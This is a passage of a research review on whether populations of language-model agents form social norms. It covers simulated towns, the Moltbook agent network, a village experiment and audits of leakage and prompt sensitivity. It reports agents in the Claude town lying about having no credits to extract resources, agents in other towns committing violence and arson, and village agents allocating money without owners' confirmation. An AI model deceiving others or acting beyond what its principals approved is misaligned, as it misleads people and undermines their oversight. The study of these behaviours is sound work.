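| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | Few, mostly in favour | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | Most votes, close to 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |

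The Grok agents began fighting within hours and were all dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they didn't earn enough credits to recharge and died within about a week. All the Gemini agents survived, although their violations kept rising until the end. Survival was therefore a poor indicator of whether agents followed the rules.

Huxiu reports 683 crimes for the Gemini town, 183 for Grok, two for GPT-5-mini and 352 for the mixed town, but the paper gives 237 for the mixed town. The paper is also internally inconsistent, listing 28 arsons by one mixed-town agent, Flora, in a table and 56 in the accompanying narrative. Differences as large as those between Claude and Gemini hold despite these discrepancies, but small ones might not.

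Each town's figures come from one run, but Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration several times and report the same general outcome each time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. This consistency also counts against calling the outcomes norms in Anagnou and Salge's sense. If ten Claude agents always build a peaceful town and ten Grok agents always destroy theirs, the model and the setting determine the result, which therefore fails the multiple-equilibria test. Smaller customs within a town might still vary from run to run.

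### Laws and lies in the Claude town

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day. Akkil and colleagues call this spontaneous, although the constitution makes civic participation compulsory and an accepted proposal restores Influence. The prompts also supplied much of the measures' content. Flora, whose role description calls for an economy in which inactivity is expensive, proposed a tax on inactive agents. Another early law, which required research claims to be testable, closely resembles an article in the original constitution. A later article covered wagers, and Kade's character description includes wagering his resources.

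A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, so agents who would have voted against it may have arrived too late. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, and 98% approval therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone agreed. Akkil and colleagues also did not measure whether the agents obeyed the articles, which they note can't be learned from counting them. The 32 new articles are evidence that the agents could pass laws, but weak evidence that they had formed 32 norms.

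The Claude town, however, had 18 verified cases of deception, the most of any town. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checked the cases it flagged against records such as credit balances. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The total excludes another 11 messages from experiments in which agents planted false claims to see how the others would respond.

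The total exaggerates how unusual the Claude town was. A lie sent to five agents counts as five, and all 29 suspicious messages came from about six episodes. The town also had ten living agents for the entire run, so its 18 deceptions amount to 12 per 100 days of agent life. Grok's agents committed four in about 40 days of agent life before they died, or roughly 10 per 100.

The agents did not break the rules spelled out in their prompts, but some lied where the rules were vague. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but elsewhere they classify it as breaking no explicit rule, and the prompts they printed contain no ban on lying. The lack of recorded violence and theft in the Claude town is therefore better evidence that its agents obeyed written instructions than that they had a general norm against taking advantage of others.

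The timing of the flagged messages may matter more than their number. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, two messages on the tenth, and a total of 29 by the end. It missed up to 200 actions because of technical failures, so an earlier lie could have gone unnoticed. Still, somebody who stopped after a week would probably have called the town honest. Akkil and colleagues argue that a town's general outcome is clear within the first week, which holds for survival and violence but evidently not for honesty.

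### Did the mixed town change its members?

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. As evidence, they compare each model's violation rate in its own town with its rate in the mixed one.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
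| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

The Claude result attracted attention because a model with a clean record seemed to have learned bad behavior. The result is based on three acts out of 8,168, all by a Claude agent named Kade on the tenth day. Kade threatened Flora, an agent running on Gemini, once and stole from her twice after she had burned down his home and the library.

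Those three acts are one incident. If the Claude agents in both towns were equally likely to be involved in such an incident, and the ten in the Claude town were about as active as Kade was there, the chance that the only incident would happen in the mixed town is 31%. If the ten were twice as active, the chance is still 18%. The numbers alone are therefore not convincing evidence of a difference between the towns.

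The story behind them is more informative, but it suggests retaliation rather than drift. Nobody in the Claude town burned anything down, so Kade had no arsonist to retaliate against there. A model with fixed tendencies can behave differently when its history contains a burned house, just as an agent in the naming game switches after a mismatch. Drift in the usual sense would mean that Kade's standards had loosened. For instance, he might have begun stealing from agents that had done him no harm, but he never did so in 4,122 actions.

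Grok's violation rate fell much more. At the rate in their own town, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions. They committed 10, nine of them by the same agent. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a peaceful majority, though later in the discussion they describe the mixed town's majority as violent. The first description is closer by headcount, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations.

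Peer influence may explain the fall, but so could other differences between the towns. Grok played all ten characters in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town, where Gemini took over Anchor and Flora, who had been heavily involved in the Grok town's first fights. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade's violation rate was 3.6% when he ran on Grok and 0.07% when he ran on Claude. But Kade was also in a different town in each case. Comparing Grok's three characters in the mixed town with the same three in the Grok town would keep both model and character constant, and the released logs should make that comparison possible.

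Retaliation may also help explain the difference. Violence in the Grok town came in chains, with a punch leading to a threat and then a theft. If most neighbours don't hit back, each punch leads to fewer others and the chain ends, even if no Grok agent has become more peaceful. Early deaths further complicate the comparison, because the 4.6% covers only the first few days of a town that destroyed itself. In the mixed town, the Grok agents averaged 759 actions each and the Claude agents 4,084, which suggests that the Grok agents died early there too or were much less active.

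Gemini's change is too small to interpret. Its three agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%, so a fall from 5.3% to 4.2% could easily be due to which characters it played.

Violations in the mixed town eventually levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the population had developed some restraint. Huxiu's account offers a simpler explanation, which is that the agents voted four to one to expel Flora and Mira. Mira, who had declared Flora her romantic partner, cast the deciding vote for both expulsions, including her own. Expelling two of the five voters would have left three agents, which matches the number of survivors. The two had committed nearly all the town's violations, so the total would have levelled off without them even if no other agent had changed. The expulsion is the study's clearest case of agents punishing misconduct, although it came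 no earlier than the twelfth day, when Flora burned 12 buildings.

A better test of normative drift would repeat the mixed-town simulation many times and change which model plays each character. Researchers could also move an agent, with its memories, from a violent town to a peaceful one and see whether its conduct changed back at once. If it did, that would suggest the agent had only been responding to its surroundings.

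Two other facts limit what the results can support. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of the models to save money, and newer models now lead the field. The paper also concludes that developers should pair models with machine-checked controls on what agents can do, and Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* page advertises "verified, governed" agents for businesses. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

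Longer observations exist, but they are less controlled. In the AI Village, agents with their own computers and a group chat have pursued shared goals for more than a year. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that the village grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day, and compares it to a field site rather than an experiment. The goals change every one to three weeks, so a habit may disappear because it is no longer useful.

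### Moltbook, a network of agents with owners

In Emergence World, one party runs every agent and the engine that applies the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that many real tasks involve agents from different organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's, so no single party controls them all.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site modelled on Reddit, on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Agents could join topical forums and comment or vote on posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they also worked elsewhere, as personal assistants or coding tools. Most ran on OpenClaw, a program that prompts an agent every few hours to look at the site and decide whether to post.

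About 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook in its first three days, and some appeared to found a religion based on crustaceans and to declare humanity obsolete. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) observes that earlier evidence about norms among artificial agents had come from simulations. Researchers therefore quickly began to study whether Moltbook's agents had norms.

### Whether newcomers adopted local ways

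In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for socialization, which they define as a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by interaction with other agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The average of these lists soon became nearly constant from day to day, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents ignored feedback from the community and did not become more like those they interacted with. No lasting leaders emerged on the site.

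That study covers only the first weeks. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 days of data and concentrates on 42 forums with 46,258 agents. Over time, posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the forums and significantly less alike in eight. The forums' vocabularies also diverged from one another. From the outside, this looks as if some communities were forming linguistic norms and teaching them to new members.

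The researchers then looked only at agents that had been active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. If members were learning from one another, these agents should have converged most. But they did not converge significantly in any of the forums where the membership as a whole had. Newcomers' first posts were also closer to the average of their own forum than to that of a randomly chosen other forum, with similarities of 0.47 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents chose forums that suited them, and that those that fitted in stayed longer.

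The second part of that explanation is weak, because agents that fitted in stayed only two days longer on average (3.69 weeks against 3.40). The first part has a more basic problem, because an agent writes its first post with the current discussion in its prompt and could pick up the local style before posting. A match on arrival could therefore be very fast adaptation instead of a choice of forum. Topic must also explain some of the match, since a first post about cryptocurrency will resemble other posts in a cryptocurrency forum. Agents' public profiles explained little of the match, but a short profile is a poor guide to the topic of a particular post. Comparing posts by one agent in two forums on the same day would help separate these possibilities.

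An agent needs memory to be socialized. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among Moltbook's features, but Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents do not appear to have explicit memories of their own past. If most agents started every visit with only a personality file and the current page, they had nowhere to store a local norm. Their failure to adapt would then come from how their owners set them up, and agents with lasting memory might behave differently.

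### Whether agents enforced anything

In *MoltNet*, by contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the 148,000 agents they followed through January and February responded strongly to social rewards, converged on their communities' norms and actively enforced them. The strong response to rewards is difficult to reconcile with Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents ignored feedback. Agents might copy the format of successful posts they see without changing their usual topics, in which case the two studies would be measuring different things.

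Enforcement can maintain a norm only if it affects the agent that broke it. Moltbook's main reward was votes. Li, Han and colleagues found that posts closer to a forum's average scored better, and they call this similarity the strongest predictor of a post's score. In their model, though, a 0.1 increase in similarity, which is most of the gap between a newcomer's own forum and a random one, is associated with a score only about 3% higher. Half of all posts scored zero or less. So even an agent that keeps track of its scores has little reason to conform.

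Criticism in the comments could work without votes, but only if its target read it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Agents that seemed to post without human prompting almost never returned the interaction when they received a comment. A reply that tells another agent off may therefore be an imitation of how people behave on Reddit, which Anagnou and Salge would call an emulated regularity. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly suggests that much of the activity across the site may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online.

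The evidence on Moltbook is stronger for shared local styles than for social norms. Feng and colleagues' claim about enforcement would be more persuasive if they showed that agents changed their behaviour after being reprimanded.

### How much people steered Moltbook

People could post on Moltbook too, despite the rule. A security failure let anyone post as any agent. The site claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, and these belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate posts people had prompted from posts agents made by themselves.

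He classified agents by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. He labelled agents with a ratio below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

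The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because OpenClaw agents don't post every time they wake. Suppose an agent posts with probability *q* at each waking, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*q* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *q*)/*q*, so the ratio is

√(1 − *q*).

The ratio is below 0.5 only if *q* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on a quarter of its wakings, with no human involvement, has a ratio of 0.87 and falls in the unclear group. The simple model can't produce a true ratio above 1, but an agent that posts a lot in some weeks and little in others could have one. So 15.3% is better read as a rough minimum for the share of agents that acted alone than as an estimate of that share.

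Li checked his method against a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing. This confirms that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners had prompted particular posts. In a second check, however, promotional language and other signs of human direction were no more common among irregular accounts, which Li interprets as evidence that timing and content reveal different kinds of influence.

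His findings about the most famous episodes are more secure because they don't depend on an exact percentage. None of the six viral phenomena he traced started with a clearly autonomous agent, and four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. Four accounts in a coordinated bot operation wrote 32% of all comments until the site stepped in, so counting messages would have made one operator's habits look like a community norm.

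Even an agent that acts unprompted follows its owner's written instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner's configuration files largely determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes rules that tell a cautious agent to treat other agents warily and to disengage if one challenges it. Such an agent would look highly resistant to social influence because of its written rules. Researchers who can't see these files can't easily tell whether agents share a habit because they interacted or because their owners copied the same settings.

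### The village in California

In June 2026, Cosmos Institute and Edge City ran an experiment that tied agents more closely to particular people. It took place at Edge Esmeralda, Edge City's temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where several hundred people live and work together for up to four weeks. Participants could claim a personal agent that read the village calendar, answered questions and looked for people they might like to meet. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents.

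Before Edge Esmeralda (2026) began, its organisers published several predictions, including that agents would settle on stable conventions within a week, such as how to introduce themselves, negotiate over schedules and give credit. They expected these conventions to stay local to parts of the village, much as different letters survived in separate clusters of the naming game.

A resident built a public forum for the agents, where they published 469 posts and worked on what Cosmos Institute calls a "living constitution". Huxiu describes the charter as spontaneous. The organisers credit participants with creating the forum, but don't specify who first suggested a constitution or whether agents followed it.

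One dispute on the forum resembled a group working out a norm. On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed to package and sell the forum's discussions. Others objected that this would turn a community conversation into a production line, and the argument went on for several rounds. A few days earlier, two apparently separate agents had contributed to a discussion from the same account, so a forum can have fewer participants than it appears to.

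People stayed in the village for anything from a few days to the full month, so some agents would have joined a forum that already had customs. This could have been a good test of whether newcomers adopt existing norms, but the organisers' summary does not compare early and late arrivals or give a result for the prediction about conventions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence either way. Cosmos Institute says the forum helped people learn from one another's practices, so a custom could also have spread because owners copied each other's instructions.

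Owners had many opportunities to steer their agents, and sent them 4,866 recorded messages, an average of about 20 per agent. Around twenty residents, without being asked, wrote explicit policies for how their agents should negotiate introductions. But owners did not supervise constantly. In negotiations that led to an accepted introduction, the agents typically took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours. In another project, agents whose values their owners had helped write divided $10,000 among village proposals, and the owners did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded.

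The agents also faced a commons problem. They shared a supply of credits for using language models and exhausted it by each serving its own user. Neither the forum nor the charter prevented this. Unlike the simulated fishers, these agents had real users to answer to.

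## Audits: which results survive closer checks

Language models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers now run with them, including the prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's metanorms and decades of work on coordination. When a group of agents settles on a convention, the agents may have reached it by interacting, or each may have recognised the experiment, or the theory behind it, from training and reproduced the published result. Critics call the second possibility data leakage.

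The importance of leakage depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the agents stand in for people, a result they reproduce from the literature in their training data is not new evidence about people. If researchers are studying AI populations in their own right, what the models learned in training is part of the subject, because deployed agents have learned it too.

### The dispute over the naming game

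Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections to the naming-game experiment. In the first, they say the program cuts an agent's list of names down to the matched name after each success. This makes another success on that name more likely by construction, and they call it trivial that the model picks the name again.

In Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the experimenters defend the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also point out that agreement within pairs doesn't explain how pairs that agreed on different names all end up with the same one. That is true of the classical game, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because if the code did the narrowing, the language models would contribute little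 to the result.

Convergence doesn't depend on a rule that leaves an agent with only one name to choose after a match. In the experiment, Llama 3.1 agents occasionally strayed from an agreed name, and whole populations that started on Q moved to M by themselves. Neither could happen under such a rule. The simulations by Passaro and colleagues also reach consensus, and they draw every choice from the model's measured probabilities for both words, whatever the agent's history.

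The second objection is leakage. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the name after a success. Many, though fewer, predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can tell whether these conventions are emergent or the models are reproducing what they have read.

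Their test shows that models can recognise the game when asked, but not that they use this knowledge while playing, when nobody mentions social science. The reply also makes several other arguments of varying strength.

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population, and the models always answered a single player. This weakens the idea that they were acting out a known result about populations, but they were simply reading the prompt correctly, since it mentions only "Player 2". The models answered before any play, and nobody asked them partway through a run, when an agent's history may show "Player 2" behaving inconsistently. Some people in the human version guessed that their partner had changed.

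GPT-4.1 had written that rational players "lock in" to the first name that works. Flint Ashery and colleagues correctly reply that this would prevent global consensus, since pairs that first matched on different names would never change them. But a model could have learned a more flexible rule: repeat the name after a success, and switch to the partner's name after a failure. Llama 3.1 agents with one line of history followed this rule almost exactly.

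With two names, even the flexible rule doesn't produce consensus if agents consider only their last interaction. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, the first plays M next time and the second plays Q. After a match, neither switches. The number of agents about to play M therefore never changes, so an evenly split population stays evenly split.

To converge, agents can take several past partners into account. Suppose each agent plays the name that most of its last five partners played. If 60% of all choices are M, the chance that at least three of five random partners played M is

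10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683.

M's share therefore rises from 60% to about 68% and keeps rising. Agents can follow this rule without knowing what the whole group will do. A model may well have learned in training that it makes sense to match recent partners, but consensus in the group would still result from the interactions.

The reply's argument from collective bias is stronger. A model could learn from a textbook that players should match, but not that they should prefer M to Q, and different models favoured different names. The bias does come from training in a broad sense, because it lies in how the model responds to mixed histories. But if "leakage" covered every effect of training, no experiment with a language model could avoid it.

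Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents following a remembered script would have ignored the committed minorities. This rules out only a script for keeping the convention, since an agent that tries to match its recent partners would also switch. The size of the minorities is more informative, because models reproducing the best-known human result should have switched when the minority reached about 25% of the population. Where a minority was needed at all, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%.

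The best evidence against recall is that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an agreed name without any opposition. Standard theory predicts that players who have coordinated will keep their choice, and GPT-4.1 predicted the same when Barrie and Törnberg asked it. This result can therefore distinguish the two explanations, whereas simple convergence may look the same under both.

### Where leakage is a bigger problem

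The naming game is a favourable case because the literature doesn't specify which name should win. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most answers cited existing research as the basis for the models' choices. Public goods games and shared fisheries also have well-known lessons, so experiments with them are more vulnerable to Barrie and Törnberg's objection.

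Even there, agents don't always reproduce the familiar lesson. In the metanorms experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, as Anagnou and Salge describe it, cheating became almost universal in two of the ten runs with very bold and vengeful agents, and agents that punished cheating were punished in turn. Anagnou and Salge also discuss pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error, with no text to remember. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, these algorithms settled on a range of prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. Machines can therefore form a norm without recalling one, though recall may still explain particular results with language models.

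Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would work as a test, because a language model can recognise a game's structure under new labels. They would prefer a completely new game, but admit that it would also have to model human behaviour in a way worth studying.

Later work suggests that models can play a game well without recognising it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe in several ways and had each model play 100 games per version. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 identified one disguised version less often than several smaller models did, yet played it at least as well. The identification rates count only cases where a model named the game in its written reasoning, so true recognition could be higher.

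*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the descriptions of 35 games and asked models to work out positions several steps ahead. Accuracy fell only mildly. It fell least when the replacements were random strings and most when they were ordinary dictionary words, apparently because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

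Both studies measure skill rather than social behaviour. A model that can play a disguised game competently might still change how much it cooperates when it recognises a famous dilemma.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* looks at the problem across the whole field. In the version of September 2026, the audit covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It applies six criteria, whose initials form the name:

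- profile: agents differ from one another, for example in background, values or personality;
- interaction: agents respond to what other agents do, and not just to figures supplied by the researcher;
- memory: agents keep and update a record over repeated rounds;
- minimal control: the prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result;
- unawareness: models can't infer what the experiment is about;
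- realism: researchers compare the outcome with data from people, not only with a theoretical model.

Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six criteria. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each criterion, for the categories closest to the experiments described so far. It leaves out studies that didn't report enough to judge, which probably makes the figures too favourable.

| Criterion | Norms, institutions and culture | Cooperation and trust | Public goods and shared resources | Coordination games | Open-ended societies | All studies |
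|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 76.0 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Interaction | 88.9 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| Memory | 81.0 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | 60.0 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | 40.0 | 29.2 | 10.5 | 40.0 | 87.5 | 37.7 |
| Realism | 24.0 | 36.0 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| Number of studies | 27 | 29 | 28 | 8 | 10 | 576 |

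Studies of norms did better than average on minimal control and slightly better on unawareness, but worse on the other four criteria. The samples are small. The 40% for unawareness appears to be eight of the 20 norm studies with usable prompts. For coordination games, it is apparently two out of five.

To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six models released in 2026 and asked which social phenomenon the user was investigating. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, and a study failed if at least three of them identified its purpose. As in Barrie and Törnberg's test, the question itself prompts the model to look for an experiment. The six models also differed from those used in the original studies, so an experiment run on GPT-3.5 in 2023 can fail because much stronger models recognise it three years later.

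The 65.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how many published results leakage has affected, but a useful warning for anyone who repeats the experiments now. In an earlier pilot review of 39 papers, older models recognised the purpose in 50.8% of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so model improvement may not explain the whole difference.

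The same six models judged whether prompts steered agents towards the result, and flagged 50.6% of them. This figure is less reliable. On a sample of 33 simulations, the auditors measured the judges' agreement with human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 and averaged 0.49. The judges also differed greatly in strictness. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1% of all studies and GPT-5.6 Terra only 28.0%. Among studies of norms, institutions and culture, pass rates ranged from 15% to 70%. The models and human reviewers disagreed partly because the models often treated an assigned personality as steering, whereas the reviewers accepted it as a way to make agents differ.

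### What changed in the reruns

The auditors also reran five experiments, which covered the telephone game, fake news, herd behaviour, social balance and the growth of a friendship network. None was a naming game, a donor game or a fishery. In the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster without an instruction to be accurate. All five experiments had public code, broke the rule on minimal control or the one on unawareness, and were presented as resembling human behaviour. Because the auditors picked experiments they already had reason to doubt, the results can't be used to estimate how many of the 576 studies would fail.

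The fake-news rerun is the cleanest audit because it removed only one instruction, which had told agents to imitate human confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. Two of the 30 agents started with a false story. Removing the instruction cut the share of agents who believed the story at the end from 56.1% to 32.8%. The instruction therefore accounted for much of the original spread, but the story still spread without it.

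In Cisneros-Velarde's social-balance experiment (2024), three agents liked or disliked one another. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, such groups tend towards patterns in which friends agree about third parties. Someone whose two friends are enemies, for example, feels pressure to take sides. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked whether the agent's new opinion of another would be negative or positive.

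The auditors gave the agents personalities, replaced the list with a group conversation and let them describe their opinions freely. A separate program classified each description as positive or negative. Using Llama 3 70B, the auditors ran both versions ten times from each of 64 starting patterns. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% in the original version to 34.4% in the modified one.

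Agents in the original version often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. This is direct evidence of recognition during play, which the recognition surveys do not provide. In the new version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically noticed the tension and kept both friendships.

Recognition may not have caused the whole drop. Conversation alone made almost no difference, while the version that added personalities had 14 percentage points fewer balanced outcomes than the original, and the version that concealed the purpose had 26 fewer. But to conceal the purpose, the auditors also hid the relationships and changed how agents gave their opinions. An agent that has to guess who dislikes whom is less likely to produce a balanced pattern, even if it tends toward balance. A better test would give agents the same facts and the same possible answers in both versions, and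 disguise only the theory.

The herd-behaviour rerun has a similar difficulty. The model changed its answer less often when it learned other agents' opinions through discussion, as in the rerun, than when it was told which answers they had chosen, as in the original. This may be because a plain list is a stronger signal than a conversation. The agents in the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues also saw a list of opinions. The formula from those experiments may well hold for agents that read such lists, but conformity could be weaker among agents that have to infer opinions from conversation.

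The main result of the network experiment, that a few agents became far more popular than the rest, survived the audit. In the 2023 original, by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list showing how many friends everyone already had. Popularity remained very uneven when the auditors hid these numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member before choosing.

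In both versions, the number of agents with *k* friends was compatible with a power law, falling in proportion to *k*^(−α) for large *k*. The estimates of α were 1.90 for the original design and 2.13 for the new one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.37 to 0.84, so the designs could still differ noticeably. The rerun also had only 300 agents, compared with 2,500 in the original, because the number of conversations grows with the square of the population. Still, agents in the new version could not have been copying a textbook rule of befriending whoever has the most friends, since they never saw the friend counts.

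*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that collective phenomena often "vanish or reverse" under its criteria. But in the figures from the five reruns, most effects only weakened, and one held up.

### Comparing simulations with people

A simulation without leakage could still be a poor model of people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour, and compares them with older agent-based models, in which simulated individuals follow simple programmed rules. Critics had long complained that researchers could adjust those older models to fit almost any pattern and rarely checked them against data.

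Larooij and Törnberg found that many of the newer studies relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the agents were believable. The Smallville researchers, for example, interviewed their agents about their memories and plans and had people judge the answers. But language models learn from human writing and are good at producing plausible answers, so a believable interview is weak evidence that a town of such agents would develop the same norms as a town of people.

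Comparisons with human data can reveal differences that believability tests miss. In OASIS, a simulation of social media, researchers gave comments an initial like or dislike and watched whether agents followed it. The agents showed a stronger herd effect than people did. Researchers who checked only whether the effect appeared would have judged the simulation a success.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make some of the old problems worse. A researcher can see why an agent acted when it follows a simple programmed rule, but not when its behavior comes from a language model's billions of parameters. A model may stereotype the group it is supposed to represent, repeat historical events from its training data, or present as a memory something that never happened to its character. Even an accurate simulation may not identify the cause, because several mechanisms can produce the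 same group pattern, as in the donor game.

The review's literature search ended in March 2025, before most of the experiments described here. In the later audit, only 24% of the studies of norms, institutions and culture met the realism criterion, which suggests that practice has not improved enough.

### Small changes in wording

An experiment can avoid both leakage and steering and still depend on details that look irrelevant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They described every agent as a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, and changed only whether the description was laid out as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

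When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted description cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The effect depended on the model:

| Model | Largest reported change in cooperation from layout alone |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

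A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated more when the instructions described the game in moral terms. The format of the play history in the prompt had little effect, usually changing cooperation by less than ten points.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found a similar problem in a game about competing AI developers, who can move safely or unsafely. The researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. Behaviour in six contexts differed from behaviour in an abstract version of the game when P stood for the safe move, but all six differences disappeared when Q stood for it, although the rules were identical.

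In another test, the researchers added a card showing the immediate consequences of each move. Only 3.3% of first-round decisions changed, and most of the differences appeared later, as the agents' histories diverged. Comparing opening moves is therefore not enough to show that two prompts are equivalent over a whole run.

These results cast doubt on exact cooperation rates and on model rankings, including that of Claude above GPT-4o in the donor game. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two models could easily be smaller than the effect of changing the prompt's layout.

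General patterns have held up better where researchers have tested them. The biased consensus in the naming game and the S-shaped response to a majority both survived rewritten prompts. There is less such evidence for the donor game and the fisheries, so it is harder to tell which of their findings would survive a new prompt.

Ye and colleagues recommend stronger checks for more ambitious claims. If a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, its result should at least hold up under more than one prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why a norm emerges needs tests of the agents' descriptions, the rules of interaction and the way results are measured. Advice to a government or a platform needs the most testing. In response to complaints about cost, they propose that researchers concentrate on the details most likely to affect the claim.

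### Behaviour outside the game

*The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts research on how a machine population behaves if the research doesn't claim that people behave the same way. This exemption is reasonable because a company might deploy many identical agents, even though twenty-four identical copies of one model are a poor sample of humanity and would fail the profile criterion. Likewise, an agent that negotiates for a company will know game theory, so researchers have no reason to remove that knowledge before studying the agent.

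An agent in these experiments may recognise that it is playing a laboratory game and behave differently where there isn't one. The naming-game prompt gives the exact number of points for a match. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. How it balances the two depends on its training and on how it interprets the instructions. A norm that forms among agents scored with points may never form among agents like this one, and other norms may form instead.

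The social-balance rerun shows how much the conclusions could differ between versions. One would suggest that Llama agents sort themselves into camps, and the other that they try to stay friends with everyone. The audit suggests that newer models recognise experiments more often. If so, standard games may become a worse guide to how those models behave at work.

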